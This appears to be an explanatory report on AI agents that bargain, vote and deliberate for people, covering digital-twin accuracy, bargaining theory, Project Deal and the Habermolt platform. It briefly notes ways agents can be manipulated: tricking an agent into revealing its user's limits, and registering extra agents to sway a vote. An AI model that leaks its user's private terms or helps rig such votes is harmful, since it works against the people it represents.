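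*Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) reports an early test on real policies. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 Brazilians repeatedly chose between two proposals from a list of 67 taken from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers trained several language models on data from half the participants, then had them predict the other half's choices from descriptions that included age, education, location and political leaning. The best model got 77% right and several others about 70%, where chance would give 50%. The models tended to do better than simply assuming that everyone supports whatever their own side's candidate proposes. All of them predicted liberals better than conservatives and graduates better than people without a degree.

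That study also found that adding the models' predictions to a small sample of participants gave a better picture of the whole group than the sample alone. This is useful for pollsters but doesn't help a participant whom the model got wrong. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), a thesis on the same idea, requires an agent to be sufficiently accurate about an individual citizen before it can extend that citizen's participation.

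An agent could know much more than a person's age and politics. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and their views on society. A language model then read each transcript and answered questions as that person. The original result was 85%. This is the model's accuracy divided by how often participants repeated their own answers two weeks later, an adjustment made because people are not perfectly consistent. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out, it doesn't mean that the model gave the same answer as the person 85% of the time.

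They have since rerun the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, one of the strongest current models, and now report the figures before dividing them by the participants' own consistency. The table shows results for 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, with the divided figures in the last column.

| Basis for the prediction | Same answer as the person | Relative to the person's own consistency |
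|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% | 44% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 76% |
| Two-hour interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| A model also trained on other people's answers to the same questions | 75.2% | 95% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

A model can get a relative score of 75% by giving everybody the same answer. With the interview and the survey answers, the model closes about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and 100%. This is a substantial improvement, and it supports the idea that an agent can learn a lot about someone's political and social views by listening to them for two hours. Demographic details, by contrast, add almost nothing.

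The interviews did not help the model predict participants' choices in games where they divided real money with others or decided whether to trust them. The model's average error was 0.27 with only their demographic details and 0.29 with the interview and survey, compared with 0.21 for the participants' own repeated choices. This is a concern for bargaining agents in particular, because someone's opinions on fairness may be a poor guide to the terms that person would accept.

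Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They went back to a group of Americans who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They gave each person's answers to a language model, which then served as that person's "digital twin". In 19 new studies, the people and their twins answered the same questions, which covered 164 measures on subjects from politics to luxury goods.

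The researchers scored each twin's answer by its distance from the person's own answer. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one sixth of the scale and scores 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748. A model given only demographic details scored 0.746, a difference that could easily be chance, and one given nothing about the person scored 0.734. Random answers scored 0.629. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that an earlier test on the same people had produced a similar accuracy of about 0.72, which becomes 0.88 after the adjustment for people's own consistency. Without a comparison with a model given nothing about the person, nobody could tell how much of the adjusted figure came from information about that person.

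The 500 answers did help in one respect, raising the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers to about 0.20, from 0.145 with demographic details alone. Suppose two people with the same background would answer 2 and 4. A model given only their background might predict 3 for both, which is off by one for each person. The twins might answer 3 and 5, which puts the two people in the right order but is still off by one for each. The right order is useful to a pollster who wants to know which customers are keener, but it doesn't help a user whose real answer is 4 and whose agent has just told the neighbours "5". A correlation of 0.20 is also weak, and it was weaker still on political questions.

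The two studies disagree partly because they asked different kinds of questions. Park and colleagues predicted answers to standard questions about politics, religion and family. People's life stories and other survey answers often bear on these, although the researchers removed questions that overlapped too closely. Peng and colleagues used new questions in unfamiliar settings. They also used older models, mainly GPT-4.1, though the newer ones they tried did no better overall. An agent for a user with settled political opinions is perhaps closer to the first situation, while one that has to predict whether its user would give up weeknight parking for a music room in the cellar is closer to the second. That agent may also have had ten minutes with its user instead of two hours.

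Results for whole groups can again be better or worse than these. On average, the twins' mean answer missed the people's mean by about a third of a standard deviation, which is about as accurate as asking ten people. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) describes how training a model to match the spread of answers in a population can make it less accurate about single responses. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), a test of personality questionnaires, found that models often kept their average error low by staying close to what people in general, or the model itself, would say. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception in that study, though a limited one.

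### The pull of the model default

Peng and colleagues measured this tendency in twins that had each read 500 of a person's answers. On a scale where 0 is identical and 1 is the greatest possible difference, the twins' answers were on average 0.252 away from that person's, but only 0.175 away from those of the same model with no information about anybody. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 measures. The next sections consider whether agents on Habermolt likewise sound more alike than their users.

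When an agent doesn't know a person's view, its default answer leans in a particular direction. Compared with the people they represented, the twins expressed more trust in others, more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare and more acceptance of algorithms in hiring. They were less accurate for people with low incomes, less education or strong political views. If Tom distrusts AI systems and has never told his agent so, the agent will probably describe them more favourably than he would.

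Tom could tell it more, of course. Whether he will bother is the subject of a mathematical model by Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*. Two users, Alice and Bob, have to make a joint decision, and each can put a wish on a line, for example from a quiet weekend to a sociable one. Each chooses how much to reveal to an agent, which fills the gaps with the model default. On average, the agent then takes the position

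$$\lambda\theta + (1 - \lambda)\mu$$

where $\theta$ is the user's true wish, $\mu$ is the default and $\lambda$ is the weight on the true wish. The weight rises from 0 to 1 as the user reveals more. The joint decision is the average of the two agents' positions.

Suppose the default is 0, Alice is at 2 and Bob is at −1. If they took part themselves, they would settle on 0.5. If each tells an agent enough for a weight of one half, Alice's agent takes the position 1 and Bob's takes −0.5, so the decision is 0.25. Alice is 1.75 away from what she wanted instead of 1.5, while Bob is 1.25 away instead of 1.5. Bob gained even though his agent also misrepresented him, because he started closer to the default.

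In the model, a user's loss is the squared distance between the decision and what the user wanted, plus the effort of briefing the agent. Because the distance is squared, each further step away from Alice's wish hurts her more than the last. If Bob wants something different, telling his agent more moves the decision away from her wish, which gives her a stronger reason to tell her own agent more. If he wants roughly what she wants, telling his agent more moves the decision toward her wish, so she can rely on that and tell hers less. Bob responds to her briefing in the same way.

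In their simulations, Chen and colleagues set the weight equal to the share of information revealed, and the cost of revealing a share $\alpha$ at $-\ln(1-\alpha)$, which starts low and climbs steeply. From these assumptions we can work out what Alice and Bob will do when each responds as well as possible to the other. The table compares the results with those for the fixed weights above, then shows the case where Bob is at 1, on Alice's side of the default.

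| | Weight on Alice's wish | Weight on Bob's wish | Decision by agents | Decision in person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob at −1, weights fixed at half | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Bob at −1, both choose freely | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Bob at 1, both choose freely | 0.63 | 0 | 0.63 | 1.50 |

When they disagree, their competition happens to bring the decision back to exactly where it would have been in person. Other numbers would give a less exact match, and a perfect match is possible only when the users are on opposite sides of the default. When they agree, Bob tells his agent nothing and ends up 0.37 away from his wish, which is better than the 0.5 he would have got in person. Only Alice informs her agent, and she ends up 1.37 away from her wish. The result largely fails to reflect their shared preference for something other than the default.

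Agents never satisfy users' wishes better overall than the users would in person, because averaging the true wishes already gives the smallest total loss. Delegation can only be better if it saves enough effort. In the example with opposed users, the effort of taking part must exceed about 0.75 per user, in the same units as the squared distances. With like-minded users the threshold is about 1.25, because the agents' decision is so much worse. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents are worth using when taking part in person takes a lot of effort, when users' wishes are close to the default, or when the AI is easy to brief.

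Some of these results follow from their assumptions. They find that nobody reveals everything, but they set the cost of doing so at infinity. More importantly, they assume that a fully briefed agent would represent its user exactly. The twins in Peng and colleagues' study had a lot of information and were still closer to the default, so the true weight may stay well below 1 however long the user talks. Alice and Bob also know where the default lies and can correct for it. Most users of a real agent don't know what it would say without their input, and if they read its opinions often enough they may come to share them, which a later section considers.

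When agents all lean toward the same default position, the error doesn't shrink in larger groups. If a thousand users' positions average 1 and every agent puts half its weight on a default of 0, the agents' positions average 0.5. Random errors would mostly cancel among so many people, but these errors all shift positions toward the default.

Some people also have to do more work than others. In the model, the user further from the default always reveals at least as much as the other user. Someone whose opinions are close to the default can install the app, skip the interview and still get a fairly faithful agent, while a conservative farmer might have to talk to his for hours.

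## Bargaining with private information and unequal agents

Even an agent that knows its user perfectly can miss a deal that both sides want. In the earlier example of the second-hand bicycle, the seller has told his agent that he would accept 60 euros, and the buyer has told hers that she would go up to 90. If the seller's agent learned the buyer's limit, it would ask for 89, and if the buyer's agent learned the seller's limit, it would offer 61. Loyal agents will therefore both hide their users' limits, even though revealing them would show at once that a deal is possible, and they may fail to reach one.

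### The deals that agents could add

The hope behind agent bargaining draws on the economist Ronald Coase's 1937 argument that transaction costs shape how people organise their economic lives. Shahidi and colleagues expect cheap agents to replace some human go-betweens, but think the more important effect may be that people attempt things that were never worth the trouble before.

ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), Obadia's programme thesis, takes an example from Krier. Two pence worth of exhaust fumes is too little to draft a contract over, so a council either closes a street to delivery vans or lets them all in. If agents handled the negotiation, each van's operator could pay the residents a small fee or use another route.

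Agents also don't get tired. In the usual economic models, people settle partly because they are impatient, whereas an agent is limited mainly by computing power. Shahidi and colleagues imagine agents that start negotiating in January 2026 for a rental in summer 2027 and keep many such talks going at once. But a person's effort can show how much they care, and that information is lost when negotiating takes no effort. They give the example of job applications, from which an employer learns less about an applicant's interest once software can write hundreds of them. The same could happen between neighbours. If Tom rings Marta's bell three evenings in a row, she learns that the drums really bother him, but she learns very little from a third message sent by his agent.

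Coase's argument about private deals assumes there are no transaction costs, and easy messaging does not eliminate them. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, treats asymmetric information, where each side knows something the other doesn't, as a fundamental transaction cost in its own right. Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if it is free to make and nobody can check it. "My user can't go above 70" is cheap talk, and repeating it a thousand times an hour does not make the agent more believable.

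### Why a buyer and a seller miss good deals

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no set of bargaining rules can ensure that one seller and one buyer trade an object exactly when the buyer values it more. The proof assumes that each knows what the object is worth to them but has only a rough idea of what it is worth to the other, and that either might value it more. It also assumes that both can walk away and that no outsider puts in money.

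Suppose the bicycle could be worth anything from 0 to 100 euros to each of them, with every value equally likely. The two agents name a price at the same moment. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade halfway between the two. Honest agents would make every worthwhile trade under this rule, but honesty doesn't pay. If each agent responds as well as possible to the other, the seller's agent asks for $a$ and the buyer's offers $b$, where

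$$a = \tfrac{2}{3}v_s + \tfrac{1}{4}, \qquad b = \tfrac{2}{3}v_b + \tfrac{1}{12}$$

$v_s$ and $v_b$ are the bicycle's values to the seller and the buyer, in units of 100 euros. The table shows why a seller who values the bicycle at 40 euros would ask for more when the buyer's agent follows the formula.

| Seller asks | Chance of a sale | Average gain if it sells | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
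| €40.00 (honest) | 52.5% | €8.75 | €4.59 |
| €51.67 (the formula) | 35.0% | €17.50 | €6.13 |
| €60.00 | 22.5% | €23.75 | €5.34 |

The seller loses a third of his sales by asking for 51.67 euros, but earns enough on the rest to come out ahead. For the same reason, the buyer's agent offers less than the bicycle is worth to her. If it is worth 60 euros to her, the agent offers 48.33, which is below the asking price, so there is no sale and the two sides miss a joint gain of 20 euros. If it is worth 70, the agent offers 55 and they trade at 53.33. Under the two formulas, they trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least a quarter of the scale, or 25 euros.

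The buyer values the bicycle more in half of all such meetings, but a sale follows in only 28% of them. The loss in euros is smaller than this suggests, because the trades that fail are the ones with little to gain. If $d$ is the gap between the two values, the share of the possible gains that they realise is

$$\frac{\int_{1/4}^{1} d\,(1-d)\,\mathrm{d}d}{\int_{0}^{1} d\,(1-d)\,\mathrm{d}d} = \frac{9/64}{1/6} \approx 0.84$$

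They gain an average of 14.06 euros per meeting instead of 16.67. That seems a good result for bicycles. If haggling in person takes an hour they would each rather spend on something else, they may gain far more by leaving it to agents than they lose through shading.

More skilful agents could not raise the 84%, however, because Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other rules do better in this case. Their proof covers every possible kind of negotiation, even one with ten thousand messages. A coordinator could replace any negotiation by asking each side in confidence for its true value and then playing both sides' strategies for them. Anyone who could gain by lying to the coordinator could also have gained by bargaining differently in the original negotiation. The proof therefore needs to examine only schemes in which both sides report honestly to a coordinator, and none of those makes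 every worthwhile trade. An outsider could fix this with a subsidy averaging at least 16.67 euros per meeting, which is as much as all the trades together are worth.

The theorem has exceptions that matter for agents. If both sides know that late drumming is worth at least 20 euros to Marta and costs Tom at most 10, a fixed price of 15 always works. Competition also helps. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* reviews earlier results in which trade comes close to full efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows. An agent that asks too much for a bicycle in a big city will lose the sale to another seller. Tom has no one but Marta to bargain with over the drums, so disputes between neighbours, which feature so often in the case for agents, are among the harder ones to settle.

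*Status Quo Bias in Bargaining* (McKelvey and Page, 2000) extended the theorem to the kind of dispute Coase had in mind. When each side privately knows how much it stands to gain or lose, and every amount in a range is equally likely, even the most efficient way of bargaining leaves people closer to where they started than they ought to be. Starting entitlements, which a later section discusses, can therefore affect how much drumming there is as well as who pays for it.

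### When every homeowner has to agree

The problem can become much worse with more people. Krier imagines a developer who wants to put up an ugly building in a residential neighbourhood. Today this would be a political fight over planning permission. In his proposal, the developer's agent must find a price that every homeowner accepts. If the residents value the neighbourhood's character more than the developer values the site, nothing gets built. Otherwise the building goes up and the residents receive compensation.

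Suppose there are 100 homes and the site is worth 600,000 euros to the developer, or 6,000 per home. Each household would lose between 0 and 10,000 euros, with every amount equally likely, and only the household knows how much. The losses will total about 500,000 euros, so a deal could leave everyone better off by sharing the gain of about 100,000.

Suppose a household would lose 2,000 euros but its agent claims 10,000. The false claim adds 8,000 to a bill that has 100,000 of slack, so it will hardly ever prevent a deal. Every other agent can make the same calculation. If they all claim 10,000, the bill is a million euros and the developer builds elsewhere.

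Krier anticipates this and suggests that homeowners join a bargaining club. Each privately enters the least they would accept, and software turns the entries into one take-it-or-leave-it offer to the developer. He argues that padding a claim can prevent a deal but can't increase the payment, because everyone receives the same clearing price. This holds for most members, but the common price has to satisfy the household with the highest entry, so that household can raise it by padding. The common price also makes the deal very expensive. Among 100 households, the highest true loss will typically be about 9,900 euros, and paying everyone that much would cost 990,000 euros. Paying each household its own entry would cost less if claims were honest, but it would give every household a reason to pad.

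A better-designed club might do better. Myerson and Satterthwaite's method gives the limit for any scheme that lets each household refuse and gets no outside money. The table compares this limit with a flat offer of 6,000 euros per home. The comparison assumes that everybody knows what the site is worth to the developer and that the developer is willing to give all of that value to the residents.

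| Homes | Building is worth more than the losses | All accept a flat €6,000 | Building goes ahead under the best voluntary scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 68% | 36% | 41% |
| 5 | 78% | 8% | 15% |
| 10 | 86% | 0.6% | 3% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | almost never | almost never |

As the group grows, the building becomes more certain to be worthwhile but less likely to get built. Households can exaggerate their losses, so a scheme has to pay them extra to be honest. If losses are spread evenly from zero upwards, these extra payments bring the average bill to two euros for each euro of real loss. With 6,000 euros per home, the developer can therefore afford to build only if losses average 3,000 or less. In a group of 100, the average is nearly always close to 5,000.

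The economists George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite proved a general result of this kind in 1990. When a project needs the consent of everyone in a large group, and its cost grows with the group, the chance that it goes ahead can fall towards zero even though everybody could gain from it. Some such deals are still possible. If the site were worth a million euros to the developer, he could pay each household 10,000 without asking about its losses. Krier's club would struggle with projects whose benefits are larger than the harm but not many times larger.

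Another option is to drop the requirement that everybody agree. If 55 acceptances were enough, a flat offer of 6,000 would succeed nearly nine times in ten. But about forty households would then have to live beside a building that harms them by more than they were paid, roughly like people who lose a vote.

Krier also suggests that residents who repeatedly name absurd prices could gradually lose voting weight or pay a regular fee, set as a percentage of the price they claim. He compares the fee to a tax on the value that owners declare for their property. The fee's effect depends on how likely the deal is. If a household thinks the building has a 30% chance of going ahead, adding 1,000 euros to its claim gains it 300 euros on average. A 10% fee costs the household only 100 euros more, so exaggerating is still worthwhile. A 40% fee costs 400 more, so the household does best to claim less than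 its true loss and hope that the building doesn't go ahead. When one household's claim barely affects the outcome, no fee rate makes the true figure clearly its best claim.

The fee also falls on people who are telling the truth. A widow who really would lose 10,000 euros might pay 1,000 a year to keep the view she already has. She would be better off if nobody had ever proposed the building. The same goes for Krier's other remedy, which makes any group that blocks a project repay the wider public for higher rents and longer commutes. (Somebody would also have to measure those losses, and tenants have as much reason to exaggerate as homeowners do.)

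These remedies could still work, because they give up one of the theorem's conditions. Myerson and Satterthwaite mention earlier work by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, who found rules under which people report honestly and every worthwhile trade happens without a subsidy. But under those rules, some people who already know what they want can expect to end up worse off than with no deal. Krier's proposal at first requires every homeowner to agree before anything happens. With the fee and the repayments, homeowners can still refuse, but they have to pay to do so.

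### What encryption and binding commitments could add

ARIA is interested in agents that can make promises they cannot break and compute with secrets without revealing them. It has backed the programme with nearly £50m. The programme's thesis describes two kinds of tool. Programmable cryptography lets people compute on encrypted data and prove they did it correctly, but it is still too slow or expensive for many uses. Secure hardware, which seals a calculation inside a protected chip, can already do similar things with weaker guarantees. ARIA suggests using it now where the stakes are low.

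The two agents in the bicycle sale could each enter a price into such a system and learn only whether there was a deal. If there wasn't, the seller would not find out how high the buyer had been willing to go. At present, an agent that reveals its user's limit in a failed negotiation weakens that user's position in the next one. ARIA also hopes for "verifiable forgetting", where an agent proves that it has deleted what it was told. Shahidi and colleagues describe a related use in hiring. A job applicant may be afraid to ask about maternity leave, but if both sides commit their agents in advance to going through every permissible question, nobody can draw conclusions from her asking.

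None of this raises the 84% limit, because Myerson and Satterthwaite's proof already allows for a coordinator whom both sides trust completely. Encryption replaces that coordinator with software. This could bring strangers closer to the limit, since they would no longer have to find someone honest, but the buyer's agent can still understate what the buyer would pay as easily as in a chat.

Proof helps more when it concerns the private fact itself. A developer could prove from its accounts what a site is worth without publishing the accounts, and that would remove one side's private information. But no document shows how much Tom minds the drums. ARIA mentions letting agents inspect each other's code. Marta's agent could use this to check that Tom's agent reports exactly what his profile contains, but Tom would then have a reason to exaggerate to his own agent.

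Commitments could also help if people made them early enough. Suppose the residents of a building agree in January that agents will settle all their disputes for a year under rules like those of d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, and that nobody may withdraw from a particular dispute. Some residents will lose individual disputes, but everyone may expect to gain over the year. Secure hardware could hold them to the agreement, and so could an ordinary contract, if a court would enforce it even against a resident who loses sleep as a result.

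### Project Deal: agents trading for 69 people

In Anthropic's Project Deal, each of the 69 employees had a budget of $100, which the company paid out afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what they had bought and sold. They told the interviewing model what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. At one employee's request, their agent talked like a cowboy down on his luck.

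The agents then traded on the company's Slack, a workplace messaging system, in four parallel markets with the same people and the same goods. In two of the markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each participant's agent had a 50% chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. Nobody could step in once trading began. People would exchange the actual goods in only one market, which was one of the all-Opus markets, and participants didn't find out which it was until they had answered a survey about all four.

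In the real market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. They found trading partners, made counteroffers and agreed on prices in ordinary language, with no fixed negotiating procedure. One person ended up with the same model of snowboard he already owned. Forty-six percent of participants said they would pay for such a service.

The mixed markets showed that the choice of model made a difference. Anthropic's estimates compare people who had Opus with people who had Haiku.

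| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | Yes |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 7 percentage points higher | No, narrowly |
| Price received when selling | $2.68 more | Yes |
| Price paid when buying | $2.45 less | Yes |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | No |

The median price was $12, so two or three dollars is noticeable. In the real market, the average person took part in between five and six deals. At that rate, having Haiku would cost a person about $14 for the week, not counting the deals Haiku failed to make. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65. The buyer pays the extra $2.68 that the seller gets, so better bargaining here mostly moved money between colleagues. The price differences don't mean that the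 goods went to the wrong people.

Anthropic suggests that people with the weaker model didn't notice they were worse off, but the evidence for this is thin. Participants rated each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. If the ends of the scale stood for the buyer and the seller, these averages would be close to 4 even if everyone had noticed. Opus bargained hard both as buyer and as seller, so ratings of deals unfair to buyers would cancel out ratings of deals unfair to sellers.

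Participants also ranked the four bundles of goods they would have ended up with. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus result and 11 their Haiku result. Chance could easily produce this split. At least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant, so people may have noticed a difference that the survey was too small to detect.

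Telling an agent to be aggressive made no significant difference to whether items sold or to what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mainly because they had named higher asking prices in the interview. After Anthropic adjusted for those asking prices, the advantage fell to about $1 and was no longer significant.

The participants were Anthropic employees who volunteered to trade cheap things with colleagues, using money from the company, which also makes the models. Anthropic acknowledges that the group was self-selected and that the market wasn't especially competitive. The price estimates cover only completed sales, so they may be too high if Opus was also better at picking good opportunities. There was also no fifth market in which people haggled for themselves. The trial shows that agents can close deals their users are mostly content with, but it doesn't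 show how many good deals the agents missed or whether people would have done better on their own.

### Agents that concede and agents that push

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, compared agents with people in a game where they could calculate the best possible result. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. Green chips are worth 50 cents to everybody. For each other colour, every player has a private value between 10 cents and a dollar. If a blue chip is worth 20 cents to one player and 90 cents to another, the first can swap it for the second's green chip, gaining 30 cents while the second gains 40. Players take turns to propose trades, three times each, and the other two accept or refuse.

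The researchers recruited 216 Americans online and paid them whatever they gained. They then had language models and a purpose-built program play games with the same starting positions. The program estimated what the chips were worth to the other players from each acceptance or refusal, then proposed the trade with the highest expected profit for itself. People, language models and the program each played only against their own kind.

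In the version with three colours, the people realised 59% of the possible gains and OpenAI's GPT-4o realised 62%. Across versions of the game, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro realised between 42% and 45%, and the purpose-built program between 74% and 80%.

People and GPT-4o reached nearly the same total in very different ways. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for, which they seem to have considered fair, even though they were playing with strangers they would never meet. The language models often offered more chips than they requested, sometimes at a loss, and other copies of the same model readily accepted. The purpose-built program asked for more chips than it offered, even though its offers were often refused.

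A generous agent does little harm when the other agents are generous too, because their users receive what it gives up and the total stays respectable. Qian and colleagues warn that a more demanding opponent could exploit such an agent, but they didn't test this by mixing the two types. The language models date from 2024, and newer ones may bargain harder. The players also couldn't talk to each other, which is most of what a personal agent does. Still, a developer who tests an agent only against copies of itself, and looks only at the total, wouldn't discover that it gives too much away.

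Users' instructions may be another source of inequality. Qian and colleagues describe an experiment by Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) in which people wrote prompts for agents that then negotiated for them. The results varied more than when people negotiated directly. Anthropic notes that this experiment found effects of people's demographic characteristics and of how they prompted their agents, which is hard to reconcile with the small effect of instructions in Project Deal. The difference may be because Anthropic's participants spoke to an interviewer that turned their answers into instructions. If so, a good interview could protect people who are bad at writing prompts.

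### Who supplies the agent

Krier doesn't expect unequal agents to be a lasting problem. He thinks prices will fall towards zero, and points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. Until then, he wants governments or charities to pay for basic agents. But unlike a phone, a bargaining agent is less useful when the other side has a better one. In Project Deal, items cost $18.63 on average when Opus sold to Opus, and $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku. Even if cheap agents become as good as last year's best, they may still lose to newer, more expensive ones.

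Shahidi and colleagues see reasons why good agents could be either cheap or expensive. Good human negotiators are expensive partly because they are scarce, and software is easy to copy. But an agent that performs better with more computing power could cost more when more is at stake. They expect the returns to extra computing to diminish eventually, and think providers may then offer agents for free and earn money from advertising or other products. The developer in Krier's example could therefore have an agent that spends thousands of euros on computing to prepare for one negotiation, while a homeowner relies on one that comes with a phone.

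It also matters who provides the agent. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish an agent that users bring themselves from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which the marketplace lends them as a bowling alley lends shoes. The borrowed agent is convenient and may know the marketplace better, but it may also steer users towards whatever earns the marketplace most. Myerson and Satterthwaite analysed an extreme case, in which the two sides can trade only through a broker who wants to maximise profit. For the bicycle, the broker does best by allowing a sale only if the buyer values it at least 50 euros more than the seller does, whereas ordinary bargaining needs a gap of 25. If it is worth 20 to the seller and 80 to the buyer, the broker pays 30, charges 70 and keeps 40. Over many such meetings, half of the possible gains are lost because trades don't happen, and the broker takes half of what remains.

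No matter who supplies the agent, the other side may also try to trick it into revealing its user's limits or accepting terms the user would have refused.

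## Combining many agents' positions into one statement

A deal that needs all of a hundred households to agree will usually fail, even if they could all gain from it. Voting avoids this problem because a voting rule produces a winner however much people disagree. On the Habermolt website, personal agents vote on which text to publish as the group's consensus statement. Low and Duys admit that their procedure is guaranteed to reach a "consensus". The meaning of the winning statement therefore depends on the agents' inputs and how the rule combines them.

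### From the interview to a winning statement

Suppose the residents of Tom's building open a deliberation on Habermolt about evening noise. Tom's agent has a profile of him from an earlier chat, and he has set its "heartbeat", a timer that regularly wakes the agent to look through the open deliberations. The agent joins those where it judges it knows Tom well enough, and writes an opinion of two to four sentences for him. According to the instructions published by Low and colleagues, the agent should open with a clear claim and avoid hedges such as "however". If the profile gives no clear signal, the agent should write that it has no clear position.

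Tom may not know the deliberation exists. He can also send his agent to a particular deliberation, in which case it interviews him about the topic before it writes anything. The questions it chooses can affect the result. Low and Duys give the example of a ban on social media for children under 15. A parent may lean towards the ban if the agent asks about children's mental health online, and against it if the agent asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do there.

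Each agent can read all the opinions in a deliberation and may propose a statement that it predicts most participants could support. Every agent ranks the proposed statements, and the platform picks the winner using the Schulze rule, a voting method. There are no rounds, and a deliberation stays open unless its creator closes it. The platform recounts the rankings whenever an agent proposes a statement or a user edits something, so the consensus can change over time. Once a week, it emails each user about the action by their agent that a language model rates most likely to misrepresent them.

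### The Schulze rule

The Schulze rule compares statements two at a time. Suppose the agents in Tom's building have proposed three:

- A: No music after nine.
- B: Music until midnight on Fridays and Saturdays.
- C: Neighbours should be considerate about noise.

Five agents rank them as follows.

| Agents | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | A | C | B |
| Two | B | C | A |
| One | C | A | B |

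C beats A by 3 to 2, because the two agents that favour B and the one that favours C all rank C above A. C also beats B by 3 to 2, because the two agents that favour A and the one that favours C rank C above B. A statement that beats every other one wins, so C is the consensus. Only one agent ranked C first, and it would have come last if each agent had voted for its favourite. C also doesn't specify when residents may play music.

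Sometimes no statement beats all the others. Suppose that among seven agents, three rank the statements A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B by 5 to 2, B beats C by 5 to 2, and C beats A by 4 to 3. The Schulze rule compares chains of victories, and each chain is only as strong as its narrowest victory. The chain from A to C through B consists of two 5 to 2 victories, so it is stronger than C's direct 4 to 3 victory over A. A's direct 5 to 2 victory over B is also stronger than B's chain to A through C, which includes that 4 to 3 victory, so A wins.

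The rule doesn't always favour a compromise. If the fifth agent in the table had ranked the statements A, C, B, A would have beaten both other statements by 3 to 2, even though two of the five agents put it last. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that a rule that lets a slight majority override everyone else may be wrong for finding common ground. They propose giving every group veto power in proportion to its size. A group can block a statement if the group's share of the voters plus the share of statements that all its members prefer to that one exceeds 100%.

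In the changed example, the two agents that put A last are 40% of the voters, and both prefer two thirds of the statements to A. These two shares add up to about 107%, so the agents can block A. The other three agents can block B in the same way, which leaves C. In the original example, the veto also leaves only C. The veto protects minorities from the statements they dislike most, but on Habermolt it could produce even more winning statements that nobody objects to because they say so little.

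Chooi and colleagues tested several voting rules on rankings of 100 statements by 100 invented personas. They applied each rule to only 20 personas and 20 statements. For each winning statement, they then measured roughly what share of the voters they would have to leave out of each group so that no group could block it. On abortion, that share was 1.1% for the Schulze rule, 6.1% for a statement picked at random and 8.7% for the statement ranked first most often. A rule based on the veto stayed below 0.1%. By this standard, the Schulze rule's winners were nearly acceptable even on a divisive topic. But a language model wrote all the statements and rankings, and real people may divide more sharply.

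The Schulze rule also keeps near-identical drafts from splitting the vote in the Habermas Machine. This is useful on Habermolt too, where agents may propose nearly the same text several times. Chooi and colleagues point out a drawback, which is that if a model writes 99 interchangeable neutral statements and one that insults a minority, the insult wins if a slight majority prefers it. Under their veto, 2% of the voters could block the insult, since they prefer the other 99% of the statements to it.

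### New statements and extra agents

Habermolt's users and agents come and go, so when an agent proposes a new statement, the other agents have already ranked the old ones. The platform inserts the new statement at the median rank in each existing ranking, and the agents can move it when they are next active. Low and colleagues call this an unbiased starting position.

In a divided group, however, a statement ranked in the middle is in a very good position. Suppose an agent adds a fourth statement, D, to the three in the table. The median rank in a list of three is second. If the platform places D second in all five agents' rankings and moves each old second choice to third, D beats C by 4 to 1 and both A and B by 3 to 2. D becomes the consensus before any of the five agents has compared it with another statement. If the platform instead places D just below the old second choice, C remains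 the winner. Low and colleagues found that each agent had exactly one ranking in every deliberation it had joined, so agents may rarely have gone back to correct such placements.

Low and Duys also acknowledge that people can manipulate the vote by registering several agents. If one of A's supporters registered two more agents that ranked the statements A, C, B, then A would beat C by 4 to 3 and win. A public vote among agents would therefore need a way to check that each agent belongs to a different person.

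### Opinions that sound alike

Low and colleagues tested whether the agents' opinions reflected differences between their users by comparing the opinions within each deliberation. They used a standard measure of similarity in meaning, on which identical texts score 1.

| How the opinion came about | Average similarity | Number of opinions |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote it from the profile, without the user | 0.745 | 766 |
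| An agent running outside the platform sent it in | 0.747 | 107 |
| The agent interviewed the user about the topic first | 0.649 | 33 |

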